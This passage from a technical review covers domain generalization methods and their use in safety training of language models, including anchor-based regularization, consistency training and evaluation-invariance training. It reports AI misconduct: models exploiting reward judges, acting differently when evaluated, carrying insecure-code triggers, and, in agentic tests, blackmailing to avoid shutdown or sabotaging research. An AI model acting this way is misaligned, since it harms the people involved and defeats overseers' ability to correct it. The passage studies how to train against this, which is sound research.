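IRM clearly performs best when the oracle is used to select models, but all the algorithms fail equally under training-domain validation. Both rules selected from the same 20 training runs, so the search had produced IRM models that mostly ignored colour, but training-domain validation did not select them.

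Leaving one domain out did not help IRM, for two reasons. With only two training domains, each trial model trains on one and sees no variation in the cue to learn from. Colour also predicts the label well in the held-out domain, so models that rely on it still score well during selection.

DomainBed also tests on each of the two milder domains in turn. With training-domain validation, pooled training scored 72.7% and 73.2% on them. Its average for the data set combines these two nearly ideal results with a very poor one, giving 52.0%, about what guessing would score.

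The result also depends on which domains the benchmark includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain remained far below the median when colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain. The gap largely closed for the baseline algorithms when the new domain had mostly reversed colours, which gave them a training domain that contradicted the colour cue instead of only weakening it.

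IRM's published accuracy on reversed colours varies accordingly. It was 66.9% in the original paper and either 65.2% or 10.1% in DomainBed, depending on the rule used to select the model. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) reports 21.3% for IRM, below the 27.2% for pooled training. Its experiments used 5,000 examples per training domain, and both figures varied by more than ten points between runs.

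For an agent, the equivalent mistake would be to choose the checkpoint with the lowest violation rate in familiar deployments. If a monitoring notice usually accompanies genuine stop orders in those deployments, this choice favours a model that relies on the notice. It is safer to choose the checkpoint using separate domains where suspected cues are balanced or reversed, and to keep other domains for the final test. Once developers use a domain to choose between models, its score is no longer unbiased evidence about unseen settings.

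### Fishr's gains and the stronger baselines

Ramé and colleagues proposed Fishr, which matches the variance of the gradients across domains, in response to the DomainBed result. With oracle selection, Fishr's accuracy averaged 70.8% over the seven data sets, compared with 68.7% for pooled training. Fishr was the only method in their comparison that beat pooled training on all five data sets of real images.

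Most of the 2.1-point advantage comes from Colored MNIST, where Fishr led by 11 points. On the real images, its margins were 1.8 points on Office-Home, 0.6 on VLCS (photographs from four collections), 0.6 on camera-trap pictures, 0.5 on DomainNet (six styles and 345 classes) and 0.2 on PACS. Without Colored MNIST, the averages are 71.1% and 70.5%.

Fish, which rewards agreement between gradients, averaged 69.1% in the same comparison. But without Colored MNIST, its average of 70.3% is slightly below that of pooled training. It scored highest on DomainNet, at 43.4%, but was 2.2 points behind pooled training on the camera traps. Ramé and colleagues report that Fish also multiplies the training time by the number of domains. With Colored MNIST included, MLDG tied with pooled training at 68.7%. AND-mask and SAND-mask, which block conflicting updates, averaged 67.5% and 67.2%.

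These figures rely on the oracle, so a comparison under training-domain validation is a fairer test of Fishr. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on four data sets. With ResNet-50, the network that DomainBed uses for real images, Fishr averaged 60.8% and pooled training 59.8%. Fishr beat pooled training by 1.7 points on PACS and 2.0 on Office-Home, but by only 0.2 on the camera traps and 0.1 on DomainNet. Fishr therefore seems to give a real but small improvement on average, with little sign of one on the two hardest data sets.

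WILDS is a useful check because it collects shifts that occur in practice, with domains that include camera locations and individual product reviewers. Zhu and colleagues report that pooled training has been hard to beat there too. The thousands of reviewers that caused problems for Fish are also from WILDS. When there are so many domains, a method that needs to compare them gets little from each one.

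Other researchers responded by keeping the pooled objective and improving the training procedure, as in *ERM++* (2023). Zhu and colleagues quote the paper's finding that this tuned baseline beat all recent methods on DomainBed, as well as earlier versions of pooled training. With vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it beat ordinary pooled training by 15%. Specialised methods also did better when built on the stronger baseline, so they can complement good tuning.

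Weight averaging is another simple improvement. The developer averages the weights over many training steps instead of keeping those from one checkpoint. The averaged weights tend to lie in a flatter part of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. In Wang and colleagues' reruns, weight averaging helped more than their new meta-learning objective did.

### Comparisons in 2026

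Newer tables still mix differences between methods with differences in tuning and pretrained networks. In *Domain-Aware Pruning*, Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026) trained their own pooled baseline on five data sets but copied most other scores from earlier work. Their baseline averaged 65.7%, compared with 63.8% for DomainBed's pooled training on the same five. Nearly all of that difference came from the camera-trap images, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 54.2%, and from DomainNet. MLDG's copied score is 63.6%, so it now appears two points worse than pooled training, although the gap in DomainBed was 0.2 points.

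The paper's own method uses gradient agreement differently, removing weights for which the domains' gradients have conflicting signs. With 20% or 40% of the weights removed, the network scored 65.9%, only 0.2 points more than the full network. SWAD, a form of weight averaging, scored 66.9%.

Nguyen and colleagues challenge making features invariant across all domains at once. Their network, MESSI, contains six small subnetworks called experts and aligns features only between domains that use the same expert. On PACS it reached 90.9%, compared with 86.2% for pooled training on the same pretrained network. Adding the experts without any alignment raised accuracy to 89.1%, so the rest of the method contributed only 1.8 points of the 4.7-point gain. Aligning all the domains reduced accuracy to 87.1%.

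They also varied the number of training domains while keeping the total amount of data fixed, using digits that were both coloured and rotated. CORAL's accuracy rose and then fell as they added domains. It fell 2.6 points from its peak with a mild alignment penalty and 7.9 points with the strongest. Adding domains can therefore reduce accuracy if the objective requires everything to stay the same across them.

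Behnam and Wang's experiments have several of the problems that make comparisons unfair. They chose the strength of their method's penalty on the test domain and froze a small pretrained network, ResNet-18, instead of fine-tuning it. Their method scored 64.3% on PACS and pooled training scored 62.2%, but both are more than 20 points below DomainBed's fine-tuned pooled baseline. When they did fine-tune the network, with photographs as the test domain, their method scored 95.0% and pooled training 95.1%. Photographs resemble the pretraining data, so accuracy there was already close to its limit. This result doesn't show whether the method would still help a fine-tuned network on sketches or cartoons.

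The table puts these comparisons side by side. Rows with different data sets or networks do not support a ranking of the methods.

| Study | Pretrained network | How the study chose settings | Data sets | Pooled training | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | ResNet-50 | training-domain validation | 4 | 59.8 | Fishr, 60.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | DeiT-S/16 | training-domain validation | 4 | 61.9 | MESSI, 66.2 |
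| Sazdar and colleagues | ResNet-50 | training-domain validation | 5 | 65.7 | SWAD, 66.9 (copied) |
| Behnam and Wang | ResNet-18, frozen | test domain, for the penalty | 3 | 64.3 | their method, 67.5 |

Changing the pretrained network from ResNet-50 to DeiT-S/16, a small vision transformer, raised the accuracy of pooled training by 2.1 points overall, twice Fishr's gain. Accuracy rose by 5.7 points on DomainNet but fell by 5.2 on the camera-trap images.

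### How much of the success comes from pretraining

All the networks in that table were pretrained on a large image collection before the developers chose any training domains. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of the problem doesn't mention pretrained weights. If the pretraining data include sketches, a test on "unseen" sketches partly measures what the network learned in pretraining.

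Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured this for CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The version they used was trained on about 400 million images from the web. CLIP turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, and the cosine between the lists measures how well the image and text match. Before any fine-tuning, they computed this cosine, called the alignment score, for each test picture and its correct label, written as a short caption such as "a photo of a dog".

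They then split five DomainBed data sets at a score of 0.21. They dropped pictures below 0.15, where many labels were wrong, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They fine-tuned the models on the original training domains and measured accuracy separately on the two groups of test pictures:

| Method | All pictures | Well aligned before fine-tuning | Poorly aligned before fine-tuning |
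|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Pooled training | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Weight averaging | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| Weight averaging with MIRO | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Training on all domains, including the target | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MIRO keeps the model's features close to those of the pretrained network. The last row is a reference for what is possible when the developer has data from the target domain.

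Ordinary pooled training made the pretrained model 6.0 points worse overall. The methods that did well mostly preserved the pretrained model's existing abilities. They still helped with poorly aligned pictures, where averaging with MIRO was 10.2 points ahead of pooled training, but accuracy remained well below what was possible.

Difficulty alone does not explain the drop on poorly aligned pictures. These pictures may be harder, since objects in them tend to be smaller, and even the reference model did 15.2 points worse on them. But averaging with MIRO was 6.9 points below the reference on well-aligned pictures and 18.6 below it on poorly aligned ones. The camera traps account for much of both gaps, which are 0.9 and 8.7 points without them.

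The clearest failure is also on the camera traps. On their poorly aligned pictures, averaging with MIRO reached 24.9%, while the reference model reached 83.2%. The pictures contained enough information to identify the animals, but the model did not learn to use it from training on other locations.

SWAD uses validation loss on the training domains to choose which stretch of training to average over, while the simpler method in the table starts averaging after a set number of steps. SWAD scored 1.9 points lower than the simpler method on poorly aligned pictures, and Teterwak and colleagues suggest that the stretch it chose fitted the training domains too closely.

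Teterwak and colleagues searched the pretraining data for the closest match to each test image and found that the similarity between the two only weakly predicted accuracy. The alignment score, which reflects how well the model learned the connection between an image and its label, predicted accuracy much better.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) studied contamination, meaning pretraining data that already contain the supposedly unseen domain. Teterwak and colleagues report that this study found a substantial effect on domain generalisation. Sazdar and colleagues put the conclusion more strongly, saying that the apparent success of large pretrained models on these tasks is often an illusion caused by contamination. This can be true even if we learn little from the nearest match to a single picture, because a model may learn how sketches depict objects from thousands of other sketches.

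Language models probably face the same difficulty, although these experiments cover only images. A developer can leave Korean conversations or a particular programming tool out of compliance training, but the pretrained model has almost certainly seen Korean text and similar tools. Good behaviour in the held-out domain therefore shows that the training carried over to a familiar setting. To estimate what the compliance training added, the developer should also measure the violation rate in that domain before the training.

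### Accuracy on the line

Training-domain validation assumes that a model which does better in the training domains will also do better elsewhere. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this holds closely for many image data sets. When they plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points lay near a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the new domain) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the training domains) + b.

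Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative distribution function. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2, so it stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. The slope a and intercept b depend on the pair of data sets, and a single line fits models of many kinds. A study of language models' personas, discussed in a later section, uses the same formula.

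If a = 1 and b = −0.8, for example, a model with 90% accuracy in the training domains has 68.5% accuracy in the new domain, and one with 92% has 72.7%. The second model is 4.2 points more accurate in the new domain merely because it is a better model in general. A method makes models more robust in a stronger sense only if it raises their accuracy in the new domain above what the line predicts.

Training-domain validation works when the line has a positive slope, because the model that is best in the training domains is then also best in the new one. If the slope is negative, this validation picks the model that does worst in the new domain.

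On Colored MNIST, test accuracy falls as training accuracy rises when models differ in how much they use colour. If a model follows colour on a share q of the pictures and shape on the rest, its accuracy is 75 + 10q per cent in the training domains and 75 − 65q per cent in the test domain, where the colour cue is reversed. If colour were instead right 80% of the time in the test domain, accuracy there would be 75 + 5q per cent, and relying on colour would raise accuracy in both the training and test domains.

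Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a benchmark may not test reliance on spurious cues at all if models' accuracy in its training domains has a strong positive correlation with their accuracy in its test domain. Whatever helps models in the training domains then also helps them in the test domain, so a method that removes spurious cues has little chance to show a benefit. This may be another reason why pooled training is so hard to beat on standard image benchmarks.

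However, a benchmark can produce a positive line and still contain a harmful cue. For example, all the models might follow colour on half the pictures and differ only in how well they recognise shapes. Those that recognise shapes better would be more accurate in both domains, so the line would slope upwards even with reversed colours. The harm would appear only as low accuracy for every model. Testers therefore need models that differ in how much they rely on the suspected cue.

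A developer could apply this to an agent by training one version to depend on monitoring notices and another to ignore them. If the dependent version does as well as the other in the held-out deployments, those deployments cannot detect this kind of dependence, and a low violation rate there is not evidence that an agent lacks it.

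## Training one behaviour across many contexts

The methods described so far compare losses or gradients between domains such as drawing styles and camera locations. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models by treating contexts as the domains. A harmful request can appear as a plain question, as a multiple-choice item, or inside a story that disguises it. The right behaviour is the same each time, so it makes sense to require equal performance in every context.

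Reward takes the place of accuracy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The loss in context c, which this literature calls the risk, is

R_c(θ) = −(average reward for responses to cases presented in context c).

### V-REx: penalising unequal losses

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed V-REx, which adds the variance of the domain losses to their sum:

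R₁ + R₂ + … + R_S + β · Var(R₁, …, R_S).

With β = 0, this is pooled training. The argument for the penalty is that if the loss varies between the training domains, it will probably change more in an unseen domain that differs in the same ways but by a larger amount. If the loss is equal across the training domains, larger differences of the same kind should change it little.

Colored MNIST shows the intended effect. A model that relies on colour has error rates of 20% and 10% in the two training domains, while one that relies on shape has 25% in both. If these rates serve as the losses, the V-REx objective is lower for shape once β exceeds 80. In the experiment, V-REx reached 68.7% accuracy when the link between colour and label was reversed, far above pooled training, but its hyperparameters were tuned on the test domain. On four DomainBed data sets with training-domain validation, V-REx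 and pooled training both averaged about 70.6%.

In this example, V-REx improves the model by making it perform worse in both training domains. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx may raise the loss in the domains where the model performs best, and that this can go wrong. V-REx cannot distinguish a domain the model has learned badly from one with noisy labels, so it can force equally bad predictions everywhere.

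### How the penalty can damage the better context

Wang and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem for language models, because rewards are more reliable in some contexts than in others. A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but an open-ended response usually needs another language model as a judge, and the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

Let R_a be the loss on the checkable prompts and R_o the loss on the open-ended ones. The variance of two numbers is a quarter of their squared difference, so with average loss in place of the sum, V-REx minimises

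L = ½(R_a + R_o) + (λ/4)(R_a − R_o)².

The slopes with respect to the two losses are

∂L/∂R_a = ½ − (λ/2)(R_o − R_a),
∂L/∂R_o = ½ + (λ/2)(R_o − R_a).

Suppose the model does better on the checkable prompts, so R_o is larger than R_a. The second slope is then positive, so improving the open-ended responses always lowers the objective. But if the gap between the two losses exceeds 1/λ, the first slope is negative, so making the checkable answers worse also lowers it.

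For example, with λ = 5, R_a = 0.05 and R_o = 0.45, the objective is 0.45. If R_a rises to 0.25 and nothing else changes, the objective falls to 0.40, although the model is worse in one context and no better in the other. Lowering R_o to 0.25 instead would reduce the objective further, to 0.20, but gradient descent adjusts both losses at once.

The result depends on the inner product of the two losses' gradients, since both losses depend on the same weights. If steps that improve the open-ended responses also improve the checkable ones, that benefit can outweigh the damage. If the inner product is near zero, nothing offsets the damage. Wang and colleagues prove that a harmful direction exists whenever the gap is large enough and the two gradients do not lie along the same line, but they do not prove that training follows that direction.

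On Colored MNIST, the gap in loss between domains came from a spurious cue, so using V-REx to reduce the gap was justified even though accuracy on the training domains fell. A gap between checkable and open-ended prompts may only reflect that one kind is harder to answer or to score. V-REx penalises variance in loss whatever its cause, so it would push the model to close this gap too.

### Anchor Invariance Regularization

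Wang and colleagues' remedy is Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR). It treats the checkable prompts as anchors and moves only the other contexts towards them. The penalty is

Ω = Σ (R_c − sg[R_anchor])², summed over all contexts except the anchor.

Here sg stands for "stop-gradient". The software computes the anchor's loss as usual but treats it as a constant when it differentiates the penalty. The gradient of each term is therefore

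2(R_c − R_anchor) · ∂R_c/∂θ,

which contains no derivative of the anchor's loss. The penalty can no longer profit from making the anchor worse. The anchor's performance may still change, because the contexts share weights and the ordinary reward also affects them.

A further step is necessary because a response is a sequence of discrete words, and software cannot differentiate a reward through the choice of words. Policy-gradient methods avoid this with the identity

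∂R_c/∂θ = −(average of r · ∂ log π(y)/∂θ),

where r is the reward for response y and π(y) is the probability that the model gives to that response. AIR accordingly adds the following term to the training loss for each response to an open-ended prompt, with the factor of 2 absorbed into λ:

−λ · (R_c − R_anchor) · r · log π(y).

If an open-ended prompt scores worse than the anchor, the bracket is positive and the term makes well-rewarded responses more likely. If it scores better, the bracket is negative and the term makes them less likely. Wang and colleagues regard an unusually high open-ended score as a sign that the model is exploiting the judge. But a model that is actually better at open-ended prompts would receive the same correction. The comparison also only makes sense if both kinds of reward use the same scale.

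One training step works as follows:

1. Pick a case and collect a group of prompts for it, including both anchors and open-ended variants.
2. Generate three responses to each prompt and score them.
3. Compute an ordinary update with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for the same prompt.
4. Subtract each open-ended prompt's average reward from the anchors' average reward.
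5. Use that difference as the bracket in the AIR term, add the term for the open-ended prompts, and update the weights.

The groups let the software measure the gap within a single case. V-REx, as Krueger and colleagues defined it, compares averages over whole domains, so it can miss a model that fails on different cases in two contexts but has the same average in both.

### The experiment

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on a mixture of three tasks: refusing harmful requests, moral reasoning and school mathematics. They used the same prompt groups for every method. During training, a fixed copy of Qwen-2.5-14B judged the open-ended safety and moral responses. GPT-4.1 rescored the open-ended responses for the final evaluation, so exploiting the training judge's quirks earned less credit.

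The table gives group-level accuracy (every prompt for a case right) in per cent. Different generating models and construction procedures produced the unseen prompts.

| Method | Safety, familiar | Safety, unseen | Moral, familiar | Moral, unseen | Maths, familiar | Maths, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.15 | 13.73 | 34.31 | 14.71 | 64.60 | 40.71 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 35.40 | 8.82 | 7.15 | 3.68 | 60.71 | 42.48 |
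| GRPO with AIR | 84.62 | 60.78 | 59.85 | 47.79 | 63.72 | 61.06 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO) lost most of its consistency on unseen safety prompts, and AIR kept much more. AIR's score on these prompts corresponds to 62 correct groups out of 102, compared with 14 and 9 for the other two methods. That lead is far too large to be chance, but the difference between V-REx and GRPO could easily be. V-REx's scores on familiar prompts deserve some caution because they are the only group-level scores in the comparison that don't correspond to whole numbers of groups.

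Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GSPO, a related reinforcement learning method. AIR raised group-level accuracy on unseen safety prompts from 16.67% to 63.73%, but on unseen mathematics it lowered accuracy from 54.87% to 51.33%. The best results came with a penalty strength (λ) between about 0.0008 and 0.001, and larger values reduced accuracy.

V-REx did little harm in mathematics because a program can check most of the answers there, including many open-ended ones. The contexts therefore have similarly reliable rewards and reach similar scores, which keeps the pressure from V-REx small because it is proportional to the gap between those scores. This fits the derivation, but the evidence is incomplete. V-REx made the model worse on safety and moral reasoning, but the published scores combine anchors and open-ended prompts, so it is unclear whether the anchors were the part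 that got worse.

Commercial models can have high prompt-level accuracy but low group-level accuracy. On the unseen safety prompts, GPT-5.2 scored 85.05% at the prompt level but only 26.47% at the group level, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.02% and 6.86%. Qwen with GRPO and AIR scored 88.24% and 60.78%, so it led GPT-5.2 by about 3 points at the prompt level and 34 at the group level. However, Qwen had trained on similar prompt groups, unlike the commercial models.

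The exact size of GPT-5.2's drop is doubtful. The prompt-level scores are consistent with four prompts per group, or 408 in total, so 85.05% would mean 61 wrong responses. Those could make at most 61 groups fail, but the group-level score implies 75 failures. The two measures may count prompts differently. The three GRPO results on unseen safety prompts do not have this inconsistency.

Another experiment deliberately broke the reward. A program gave open-ended responses full marks for containing typical refusal phrases, while the anchors kept their reliable checks. With GRPO alone, the model earned nearly full marks but did badly when a stricter judge assessed its safety. With AIR, it also learned to earn the marks, but its assessed safety was much better. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because when anchors and open-ended prompts both score close to the maximum, the gap between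 them is close to zero and so is the AIR term. If the term caused the improvement, it must have done so earlier in training.

### What "unseen" means here

The unseen prompts differed in who wrote them and how, but they were still text prompts for the same three tasks. The experiment did not test the model in a new kind of deployment, such as a long session with access to a company's servers. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) treats it as a separate assumption that behaviour learned in training carries over when developers give the model tools and let it act. The paper cites a study in which standard preference training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Wang and colleagues also trained only one base model, Qwen-2.5-14B, so how much AIR's advantage depends on that model is unknown.

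AIR needs a reliable anchor for every case, but the usual anchors suit agents poorly. Choosing "stop the task" from a list shows that the model can identify the right action, which is easier than stopping when a task is nearly finished. A short sandbox task might be a better anchor, because software can check the log to see whether the agent stopped. However, the model could come to treat the sandbox as a sign that it is being tested, and a good score would then partly reflect test awareness.

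Refusing harmful requests is also different from complying with oversight, since a model could refuse every harmful request and still keep working after a shutdown order. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a direct test of whether agents comply with such an order, but the test does not cover an agent that manipulates its operator into never giving one.

The two behaviours need different prompt groups as well. A harmful request should get the same response however it is disguised, so all versions can share a group. The right response to a stop order depends on the authority behind it. A developer who put genuine and forged orders in one group and rewarded the same response to both would train the agent to obey forgeries or to ignore genuine orders. Each group of stop orders should keep the authority fixed and vary only details that should not matter, such as wording, language and tone.

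### Earlier attempts with preference training

Before AIR, two groups of researchers had applied similar objectives to preference training, in which a reward model learns from human choices between responses and then scores a language model's output. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses the V-REx penalty without domain labels. A classifier divides the responses into two groups to maximise the difference in their average reward, and the language model is then trained to raise the average reward while reducing that difference. The method also loosens the usual limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, but only for the harder group.

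GPT-4 judged how two versions of Llama 2 7B responded to harmful prompts, one trained with the new method and the other with ordinary preference training. It preferred the new method's responses in 40.4% of comparisons and the other version's in 25.9%. Without the group penalty, those figures were 31.1% and 30.1%, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. The new method also did better than ordinary preference training on harmful prompts and news articles from other data sets.

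The variance penalty seems to have helped in one study and hurt in the other. This is probably because Zheng and colleagues scored both of their groups with the same reward model, so neither group's rewards were much more reliable than the other's. But their groups are also less informative than real domains. The classifier sorts responses by score, so the groups mainly separate easy material from hard and don't necessarily differ in any cue that will change in deployment.

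Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, applied meta-learning to the reward model. As the language model trains, its responses drift away from those that people compared, and the reward model becomes worse at telling them apart. MetaRM takes a trial step that makes the reward model's scores for the new responses more spread out. It then computes the ordinary preference loss at the temporary weights and uses that gradient to update the original ones. If J measures the spread, L is the preference loss and η is the length of the trial step, then

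L(θ + η∇J) ≈ L(θ) + η · (∇L · ∇J).

This is MLDG's inner-product term in another form. It favours weights where spreading out the scores also lowers the preference loss. However, J rewards any difference between the scores and contains no information about which new response is better.

The researchers alternated between updating the reward model and training Llama 2 7B. People then compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training. On harmlessness prompts, MetaRM won 48%, 63%, 72% and 68% of the comparisons in successive rounds. Its win rate also peaked in the third round on helpfulness prompts, and in the fourth on summaries. Each win rate was based on 100 prompts, so the small declines after the peaks may be due to chance.

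### Other ways to make behaviour stable

Consistency training replaces the anchor's score with the model's own response to a plain prompt. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to behave the same when a prompt also contained a leading question or a disguise for a harmful request. One version of the method trains the model to match its responses to the plain prompt, and the other trains it to match its internal activations. Both reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user's beliefs, by about the same amount, but matching responses worked better against disguised harmful requests.

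*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing, training on 100 harmful requests and testing on 100 others. The response to the plain request is the reference for the response to the disguised one, so the comparison is one-sided, as in AIR, and no program has to check the answers. But if the response to the plain request is wrong, training spreads the mistake to the other contexts. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, notes that consistency training has amplified sycophancy in some models built for such experiments.

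*Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShaPO, which looks for weights at which safe behaviour survives small changes to those weights. It does not use different contexts. A simple classifier is first trained to separate safe from unsafe responses using the model's internal activations, and is then used to select the 1% of candidate units most related to safety. Training moves the selected weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original model.

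Yang and colleagues trained on one collection of safety preferences and tested on four others. With Llama-3-8B, unsafe responses averaged 22.85% for DPO, a standard method that learns directly from preferences, and 1.37% and 0.70% for two versions of ShaPO. Dr.DPO, a variant of DPO designed for unreliable preference labels, already reached 2.09%, so most of that reduction does not come from ShaPO's weight changes. The table shows the effect of adding only the weight changes to ordinary DPO, measured as the average percentage of unsafe responses on the four unseen collections according to two automated judges.

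| Weights that training perturbs | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 28.78 | 16.91 |
| Random selection | 28.56 | 16.87 |
| All | 26.83 | 15.12 |
| Safety-related only | 26.31 | 14.12 |

The perturbation alone lowers the rate by less than three points, and at most one point of that comes from restricting it to safety-related weights.

Some recent work uses the term "meta-learning" for something closer to pooled training. *META-IR* (Miraj, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to examine a prompt for hidden risks before it responds, and treats each family of adversarial prompts as a task. The outer update raises the average reward over those families, but the published formula lacks the trial step that distinguishes MLDG from pooled training. The final version reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 48.2% to 8.9%. On Qwen-2-7B, the rate rose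 from 23.7% to 39.5% between the first and second rounds before falling to 9.2%.

### The closest work on oversight

No published study appears to apply MLDG, Fish or Fishr to oversight compliance, so it is an open question whether gradient alignment would help an agent accept correction or shutdown. The results on refusals are only indirect evidence.

The nearest attempt is a method for making a model behave the same whether or not it is being evaluated. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, proves that the less a model's internal activations reveal about whether it is in evaluation or deployment, the less its behaviour can differ between the two. The proposed method tries to reduce that information by training a small classifier to tell evaluation from deployment using the activations, while the language model is trained to make the classifier fail.

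Santos-Grueiro tested this on two open-weight models with three deliberately constructed failures: sycophancy (agreeing with a user because of the user's persona), writing insecure code when a trigger appears, and leaking memorised private data. The method could suppress all three without measurably reducing usefulness, but the internal changes varied. For sycophancy, the unwanted behaviour and the classifier's success both fell sharply at a moderate training strength. For insecure code, the behaviour disappeared even though the classifier could still tell the settings apart, so the model still had the information it would need to behave differently. In some runs on the second model, stronger training for invariance brought a suppressed failure back.

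## Choosing what the training data teach

A developer can also keep an ordinary training objective and change the data to alter what the model learns, or restrict which of its weights the training updates. Experiments with these methods are more relevant to oversight than those on special objectives, because several test whether an agent resists being shut down or replaced.

### Why chat training did not carry over to agents

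In the agentic misalignment tests, a model works as an agent inside a fictional company. In one scenario, it learns from e-mails that it will soon be shut down and that the person in charge of the shutdown is having an affair. Models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 family, sometimes responded with blackmail.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's failures mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools. That had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

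An earlier Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025), found a similar gap. A model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks still misbehaved in agentic settings after chat-style safety training, though more varied safety training helped.

Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI, when safety training gives no guidance. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged a rival's research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

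Kutasov and colleagues narrowed the gap with a simple change to the chat data. They left the users' harmful requests as they were, but added descriptions of tools and more varied system prompts (the developer's standing instructions). The tools were of no use for the requests and none of the tasks was agentic, but behaviour in the agentic tests still improved somewhat faster during training. This change is close to adding a training domain, since it varies a factor that should not affect the right answer.

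*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay without experiments, recommends training on more kinds of decisions as well as more contexts. It also warns that teaching a model to describe its goals in a way that conflicts with the rest of its training could backfire, because a model that reasons well may notice the conflict.

### Cases like the test, or advice about ethics

Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios that resembled the tests. The table gives the model's average misalignment rate across three of those tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

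| Additional training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Test-like cases, keeping only good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases with better reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, on a larger scale | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The small drop to 15% is surprising because every example showed an assistant declining an opportunity very similar to those in the tests. To get better reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction when generating the responses and removed it before training. The best instruction told the model to acknowledge uncertainty, work openly within established rules and leave final decisions to humans. With this instruction, the model acted no better than before, but it explained why it would not misbehave.

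In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. For instance, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model discusses what to do. This looks much less like the tests, since the model has no tools and nothing of its own at stake, yet 3 million tokens did as well as 85 million tokens of test-like cases. (The post's introduction puts the resulting misalignment rate at zero, but its detailed comparisons imply about 1%.)

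The advice data generalised better than the test-like data, but their lower similarity to the test may not be the reason, because Claude had also rewritten each advice response with the relevant part of its constitution in view. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The quality of the responses therefore seems to matter more than the choice of scenario. A fair comparison would apply the same rewriting to the test-like responses.

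Anthropic's separate automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct than the three tests, supports the advice data more clearly. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like cases improved the test scores without a matching improvement in the assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training on close copies of a test also means that the test can no longer serve as a held-out domain.

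Other work from Anthropic also suggests that a small, well-chosen data set can substantially improve alignment. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for ways to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. The best solution used just over 2,000 simple examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on alignment benchmarks, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions, and picking the best of many scores tends to overstate performance. The experiment also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

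### Constitution documents and stories

A developer can describe good behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model (a pretrained model that has not yet learned to act as an assistant) on these texts before any chat training. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail or anything like the test scenarios, and many only described difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 stories that modelled good "mental health", such as staying calm and setting boundaries, reduced misalignment by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

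These rates are not comparable with those in the table, which come from a model that had already completed its normal training.

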